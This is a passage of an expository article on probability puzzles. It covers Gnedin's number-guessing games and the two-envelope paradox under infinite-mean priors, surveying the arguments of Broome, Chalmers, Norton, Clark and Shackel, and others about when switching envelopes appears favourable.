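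The chooser can thus keep the guesser's winning probability as close to 1/2 as he likes, but by Claim 2 he can never hold it to exactly 1/2. Since she can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin, Gnedin concludes that the value of the game, the winning probability that neither player can improve on by more than an arbitrarily small amount, is 1/2. The chooser has no optimal strategy, because a larger N is always better for him. Blind guessing is optimal for the guesser because it guarantees the value, yet a random threshold does better against everything the chooser can do. Gnedin notes that this cannot happen in a game with finitely many options. In such a game, the chooser would have an optimal strategy that held every guessing rule, including the random threshold, to the value.

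*American Scientist* invites readers to solve a finite version of the game, in which the chooser must use whole numbers from 1 to 100. Gnedin's solution gives a value of 1/2 + 1/198, or about 0.505. The chooser draws k uniformly from 1 to 99 and writes k and k + 1. The guesser draws t uniformly from 2 to 100. The larger number, k + 1, is always in that range, so t equals it with probability 1/99 and then separates the pair.

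Gnedin's solution shows that the chooser should write a 1 as part of the pair (1, 2). He loses if the guesser sees the 1, but without that pair she would also be certain to win when she sees a 2. The magazine also offers a tempting argument that he should never write a 1, because she wins if she sees it. By the same reasoning, he should never write a 2 either, and so on until no numbers are left.

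If the two play for ever, the chooser can remove even the guesser's small remaining advantage. Gnedin's strategy for the chooser is to use N = n² in round n. The guesser's expected number of wins above half then totals less than one over all rounds, so in the long run she wins exactly half of them.

### More than two numbers

With more than two numbers, whether seeing their values helps depends on what the player has to guess. In Diamond's version, the player turns over n slips one at a time and, before turning over each new slip, guesses where its number will rank among those already visible. Blind guessing gets the whole order right with probability 1/n!, which is 1/6 for three slips. Diamond proved that the player can always do better by using the values.

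In the game of googol, the player also turns over the slips one at a time, but to win she has to stop at the largest number. Gnedin (1994), in *A Solution to the Game of Googol*, showed that whenever there are more than two slips, the chooser can draw the numbers so that their values don't help the player. Her best rule then depends only on how the numbers she has seen rank against each other.

Gnedin later studied a game in which the chooser writes 52 different numbers on cards, shuffles them and deals them into two piles. The guesser looks through one pile and says which pile contains the largest of the 52 numbers. If each pile has 26 cards, she can compare the highest number she sees with a random threshold and win more than half the time, as in Cover's game. If she sees 25 cards and the other pile has 27, she can win with probability 27/52 by always naming the larger pile. The chooser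 can prevent her from doing better, even if she knows his strategy, by drawing an upper limit from an extremely spread-out distribution and then drawing all 52 numbers uniformly between 0 and that limit. Whatever she sees, the probability that her pile contains the largest number then stays close to 25/52.

The theorem still applies to the highest numbers in the two piles, so at least one of them must give some information about which pile wins. If the piles are unequal in size, that information can be too weak to raise the smaller pile's chance of winning to 1/2, and the guesser's best choice is then always the larger pile. When the piles are equal, each starts with a chance of exactly 1/2, so even slight information can make one pile the better choice.

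## Envelopes whose expected contents are infinite

Switching can look profitable at every amount even when the other envelope is more likely to hold half the participant's amount than double it. If the probability of double is 2/5 and the probability of half is 3/5, the other envelope holds 1.1 times her amount on average. Some proper priors favour switching in this way whatever amount she finds, and all such priors give the envelopes infinite expected contents. Samet and colleagues do not discuss this case.

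### Broome's prior

The philosopher John Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, set out to correct the view that the puzzle disappears once a person has a prior for the amounts. In one of his examples, the smaller amount M can be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, with

P(M = 2^n) = 2^n/3^(n+1) for n = 0, 1, 2, ...

These probabilities are 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. Each is two thirds of the one before, and they add up to 1. A fair coin toss determines which envelope the participant gets.

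If she finds 1, the other envelope must hold 2. If she finds 4, the pair is either (4, 8) or (2, 4). She holds the 4 from the first pair with probability (1/2)(4/27) = 2/27, and the 4 from the second with probability (1/2)(2/9) = 3/27. So the other envelope holds less with probability 3/5 and more with probability 2/5. The odds are the same for every amount a above 1, and the other envelope then holds on average

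(3/5)(a/2) + (2/5)(2a) = 1.1a.

Gill uses the same prior but gives 3/5 as the probability that the other envelope holds more. This must be a slip, because the other envelope would then hold 1.4a on average, and he too gives the average as 1.1a.

As the theorem requires, the order of the two amounts depends on the amount the participant finds. If she finds 1, she certainly has the smaller amount. If she finds anything else, she has the smaller amount with probability 2/5. She could guess that 1 is the smaller amount and any other amount is the larger, and she would be right with probability 2/3. When she finds more than 1, she probably has the larger amount, but switching still has a higher expected value because doubling her money gains twice as much as halving it loses.

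The philosopher John Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, describes a family of such priors, in which each probability is k times the one before and k lies between 1/2 and 1. Broome's prior has k = 2/3. With k = 0.9, the other envelope holds double with probability 0.47, and switching gains 21% on average at every amount above 1. As k approaches 1, this probability approaches 1/2 and the gain approaches the familiar 25%. At k = 1 all pairs would have equal weight, which is the improper prior again.

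### When switching looks better at every amount

Suppose the participant finds x. She has the smaller amount with a probability proportional to P(M = x), and switching then gains x. She has the larger amount with a probability proportional to P(M = x/2), and switching then loses x/2. The average gain is therefore positive exactly when

P(M = x) > (1/2)P(M = x/2).

This condition is much weaker than even odds, which would require the two probabilities to be equal. If it holds for every amount she might find, switching always looks better. A prior with a largest amount cannot meet it for every amount, because the left-hand side is zero at the largest.

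For amounts that vary continuously, the density at x only has to exceed a quarter of the density at x/2. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox* (1994), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an example in which the density is proportional to x^(−1.5) above some minimum. An amount below twice the minimum must be the smaller of its pair, so switching doubles it. For any larger amount, switching gains about 12% on average.

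Any prior that makes switching favourable at every amount must have an infinite mean. Let X1 be the amount in the participant's envelope and X2 the amount in the other. If the average of X2 given X1 = x is greater than x for every x, and the means are finite, then averaging over x gives E(X2) > E(X1). But the coin toss gives X1 and X2 the same distribution, so E(X2) = E(X1), which is a contradiction.

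Ackermans also proves this directly from the condition. Suppose m is a possible value of the smaller amount M, with probability c. By the condition, 2m has a probability above c/2, 4m above c/4, and so on. Each of these infinitely many amounts therefore contributes at least cm to the mean of M, so the mean is infinite. In Broome's prior the contributions grow, from 1/3 to 4/9 to 16/27 and so on. Norton credits Nalebuff with proving in 1989 that the puzzle requires infinite means, and extends the result to a wider class of games.

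Having no largest amount is not enough to make switching gain on average at every amount. In an example from Clark and Shackel's *The Two-envelope Paradox*, the smaller amount M is 1 with probability 1/2 and 2^n with probability 1/3^n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each envelope holds 3.75 on average. Switching gains on average at 1 and 2 but loses at every amount from 4 upwards. Weighted by their probabilities, the gains are 1/4 and 1/12. The losses are 1/9, 2/27, 4/81 and so on, which add up to 1/3 and cancel the gains.

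### Chalmers's diagnosis

Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, divides the argument for switching into three claims:

1. Whatever amount x is in my envelope, the other is equally likely to hold 2x or x/2.
2. So, whatever x is, I would expect to gain by switching if I knew it.
3. So I should switch now, without knowing it.

If the mean is finite, claims 1 and 2 are false. If it is infinite, claim 2 can be true, and the mistake is the step from claim 2 to claim 3.

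To isolate that step, Chalmers borrows the St. Petersburg game. For each envelope separately, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and puts in 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible amount adds 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite. Whatever finite amount the participant finds in her envelope, the expected value of the other is still infinite, so she would want to switch. But because the same procedure filled both envelopes, she has no reason to switch before looking.

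Chalmers explains that when the expected value is infinite, any particular result is disappointing, so a player who has seen her result would always like to try again. It does not follow that she should want a different envelope before she has seen anything.

In this variant she can be almost sure that switching will cost her money. If she finds 1,024, the other envelope holds less with probability 511/512 and more with probability only 1/1,024, yet its expected contents are still infinite. So correcting her beliefs about which envelope holds more does not remove the argument for switching.

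The theorem refutes claim 1, the even-odds premise, whether the mean is finite or infinite. Claim 2 can still hold when the mean is infinite, and in that case the theorem does not address the step to claim 3. Two years before the 2004 note, Chalmers already took it as well known that claim 1 is false for priors like Broome's.

The step fails because the average gain from switching depends on how one adds it up. With Broome's prior, each pair of amounts contributes a gain and an equally likely loss of the same size:

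1/6 − 1/6 + 2/9 − 2/9 + 8/27 − 8/27 + ...

Grouping the terms by the amount in the participant's envelope gives 1/6, then −1/6 + 2/9 = 1/18, then −2/9 + 8/27 = 2/27, and so on. Every group is positive, which is claim 2. Every group is negative if the terms are grouped by the amount in the other envelope, and zero if they are grouped by pair. The sum depends on the grouping because the gains alone have an infinite total, and so do the losses.

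The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* calls the failed principle "expectation conglomerability". Under this principle, an option that has a higher expected value than another given every possible outcome of some observation also has a higher expected value before the observation. Here both expected values before the observation are infinite, so neither is higher.

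Chalmers had made a similar point in 1994 and concluded that the infinite case was merely counterintuitive. He later added a note that this resolved only the "numerical" paradox, not the "decision-theoretic" one. Two infinite means can be equal without contradiction, but that does not explain why a preference the participant is certain to have after looking should not guide her before she looks.

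### Does switching have an average gain?

Broome argued in 1995 that the puzzle still had no satisfactory solution. One response is that the average gain from switching is undefined, so there is no reason to switch. Clark and Shackel attribute this view to Arntzenius and McCarthy's *The two envelope paradox and infinite expectations* (1997).

Norton argues for it in detail. He compares the sum to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which seems to equal 0 or 1 depending on where one puts the brackets. He also shows that if the participant plays repeatedly and always switches, her average gain per game never converges. However large a limit one sets, after enough games the average gain or loss exceeds it with probability greater than 1/2, because a single huge win or loss can outweigh all the earlier results.

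Clark and Shackel objected that the average gain can come out finite and positive. In their example, M is 1 with probability 1/6, and the probability that M is 2^n is half the probability that it is 2^(n−1), plus 1/4^n. The condition for favouring switching therefore holds at every amount, though by a shrinking margin. The gains add up to 7/12 when grouped by the participant's own amount, to −7/12 when grouped by the other amount, and to 0 when grouped by the total in both envelopes.

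They concluded that only the last calculation is correct, because it always counts a gain together with the equally likely loss. Grouping by the participant's amount counts the gain from swapping 8 for 16 before the loss from swapping 16 for 8, so the running total always omits the loss that matches the latest gain. In the ten-pair example, the loss from swapping the largest amount brings the total down to zero, but an unbounded prior has no largest amount.

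Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, replied that standard decision theory does not rank switching against keeping. The theory defines an expected gain only if the sum over outcomes converges absolutely, meaning it stays finite even when losses count as positive. They also found the rule about grouping redundant, because anyone who thinks the symmetry of the envelopes should govern the calculation already has a reason to be indifferent without calculating anything.

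Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, answered that ordinary convergence is enough. The textbook definition, as Ackermans gives it, supports Meacham and Weisberg. There is also a good reason for it, since a gamble's possible outcomes come in no particular order and its value should not depend on the order in which someone lists them.

Clark and Shackel's main defence is that the calculation should follow the way the envelopes were filled. They describe a second game in which someone fills the first envelope and then puts half or double that amount in the other, with the odds from their earlier example. They say a person holding the first envelope should switch in this game, for an average gain of 7/12. But every pair of amounts has the same probability in both games. This was not true of the coin-toss game with Ali and Baba, where one envelope held more on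 average. Switching also does not change what is in either envelope, so it is hard to see why the person should switch in one game and be indifferent in the other.

The two sides also disagree about a participant who looks in her envelope first. Meacham and Weisberg say she should switch, because only two outcomes remain and their average is finite and favourable. Clark and Shackel say looking makes no difference unless she finds the smallest possible amount.

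Norton's analysis of repeated play supports switching after looking. With Broome's prior, a participant who switches only when she finds 16 gains 1.6 on average per switch. If she switches at every amount up to 512, she gains about 2.22 per game on average, counting the games in which she keeps her envelope. Raising the limit increases this gain without bound. But if she removes the limit and always switches, she does no better than if she never switched, because she exchanges one envelope for another with the same distribution.

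### Which decision rule is at fault?

If the average gain is undefined, indifference before looking needs another justification. Dietrich and List (2005), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, base it on the principle that two gambles are equally good if they give every amount the same probability, as the two envelopes do. Comparing the envelopes' infinite means would also give indifference, but it would make an envelope with an extra dollar added no better than the original.

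Dietrich and List agree with Chalmers about the faulty step, and reject the rule that you should prefer an option now if you would prefer it after learning which of several events had occurred, whichever it was. This rule resembles the dominance principle, that an option is better if it turns out better in every possible state. But a participant who finds 2 does not know the state, since the other envelope may hold 1 or 4, and switching is better only if it holds 4. The rule also leads to a contradiction when combined with maximising finite expected values, because it implies that she should switch when applied to the possible amounts in her envelope, but keep her envelope when applied to those in the other.

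They show that the same step can fail without infinite means. Suppose both amounts are fractions strictly between 0 and 1, with the same distribution, and every pair of fractions is possible. A person who judges options only by their best possible result will always switch after looking in one envelope, because the other could hold an amount closer to 1. Before looking, she has no reason to prefer either envelope.

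Ackermans distinguishes five ways of getting from "better whatever I see" to "better now". One is a plain error, the claim that E(X2) is greater than E(X1) when both are infinite. The other four rely on decision rules:

- Switch if the gain you would expect after looking is positive on average.
- Value an option now at what you expect to value it at later.
- Avoid an option that you are certain to regret, unless the alternative has the same defect.
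- Choose an option if its expected gain is positive given each event in a list that covers every possibility.

He treats the infinite case as a reason to doubt these rules. He points out that the average in the first rule is a forecast of what the participant will expect after looking, not the expected gain from switching now.

The third rule, which Ackermans takes from the philosopher Alan Hájek, may be less vulnerable than Ackermans suggests. If the participant will open whichever envelope she ends up with, she is certain to regret either choice, so the exception applies. The rule favours switching only if she will see the contents of her first envelope whatever she decides.

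Chalmers rejects the fourth rule as a general principle, but suggests that it might hold when all the expected values are finite and the sums converge absolutely. He leaves open whether a weaker restriction would be enough. Ackermans doubts that the rule is valid at all. His claim that the average gain is undefined exactly when switching looks better at every amount is too strong. In one of Clark and Shackel's examples, M is 1, 2, 4 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Switching gains on average only at 1 and breaks even at every other amount, but the average gain is still undefined because its sum, 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 + ..., doesn't converge.

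Chalmers therefore answers part of Broome's complaint. He identifies a false principle behind the argument for switching, but does not identify all the cases in which that principle can be trusted.

### Cutting off the prior

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the value of money to a person has an upper limit. Gill considers this an easy way out, because the difficulty does not depend on anything being infinite. Cutting off a prior like Broome's at an amount so high that a million draws would hardly ever reach it makes the mean finite, but switching still looks better at almost every amount.

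Suppose M follows Broome's prior but cannot exceed 2^99. Its mean is about 3.1 trillion, although M is 1 or 2 more than half the time. Over a million games, the average of M has less than one chance in 200 of reaching a billion. Switching gains at least 10% on average at every amount except the largest, 2^100, which the participant holds with probability 6 × 10^(−19). As in the ten-pair example, the loss at that amount cancels the gains at all the other amounts.

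This prior belongs with the finite cases in Chalmers's classification, and claim 2 is false for it. But the claim is false only at an amount that nobody would ever see, so in practice the participant is in the same position as with Broome's full prior. Gill also concludes here that averages are no guide to action.

He is right that a mean of 3.1 trillion is little help in predicting what she will find in an envelope. The averages for particular amounts are more useful. If she finds 16, the other envelope holds 8 or 32, and over many games in which she finds 16, her average gain from switching would settle near 1.6.
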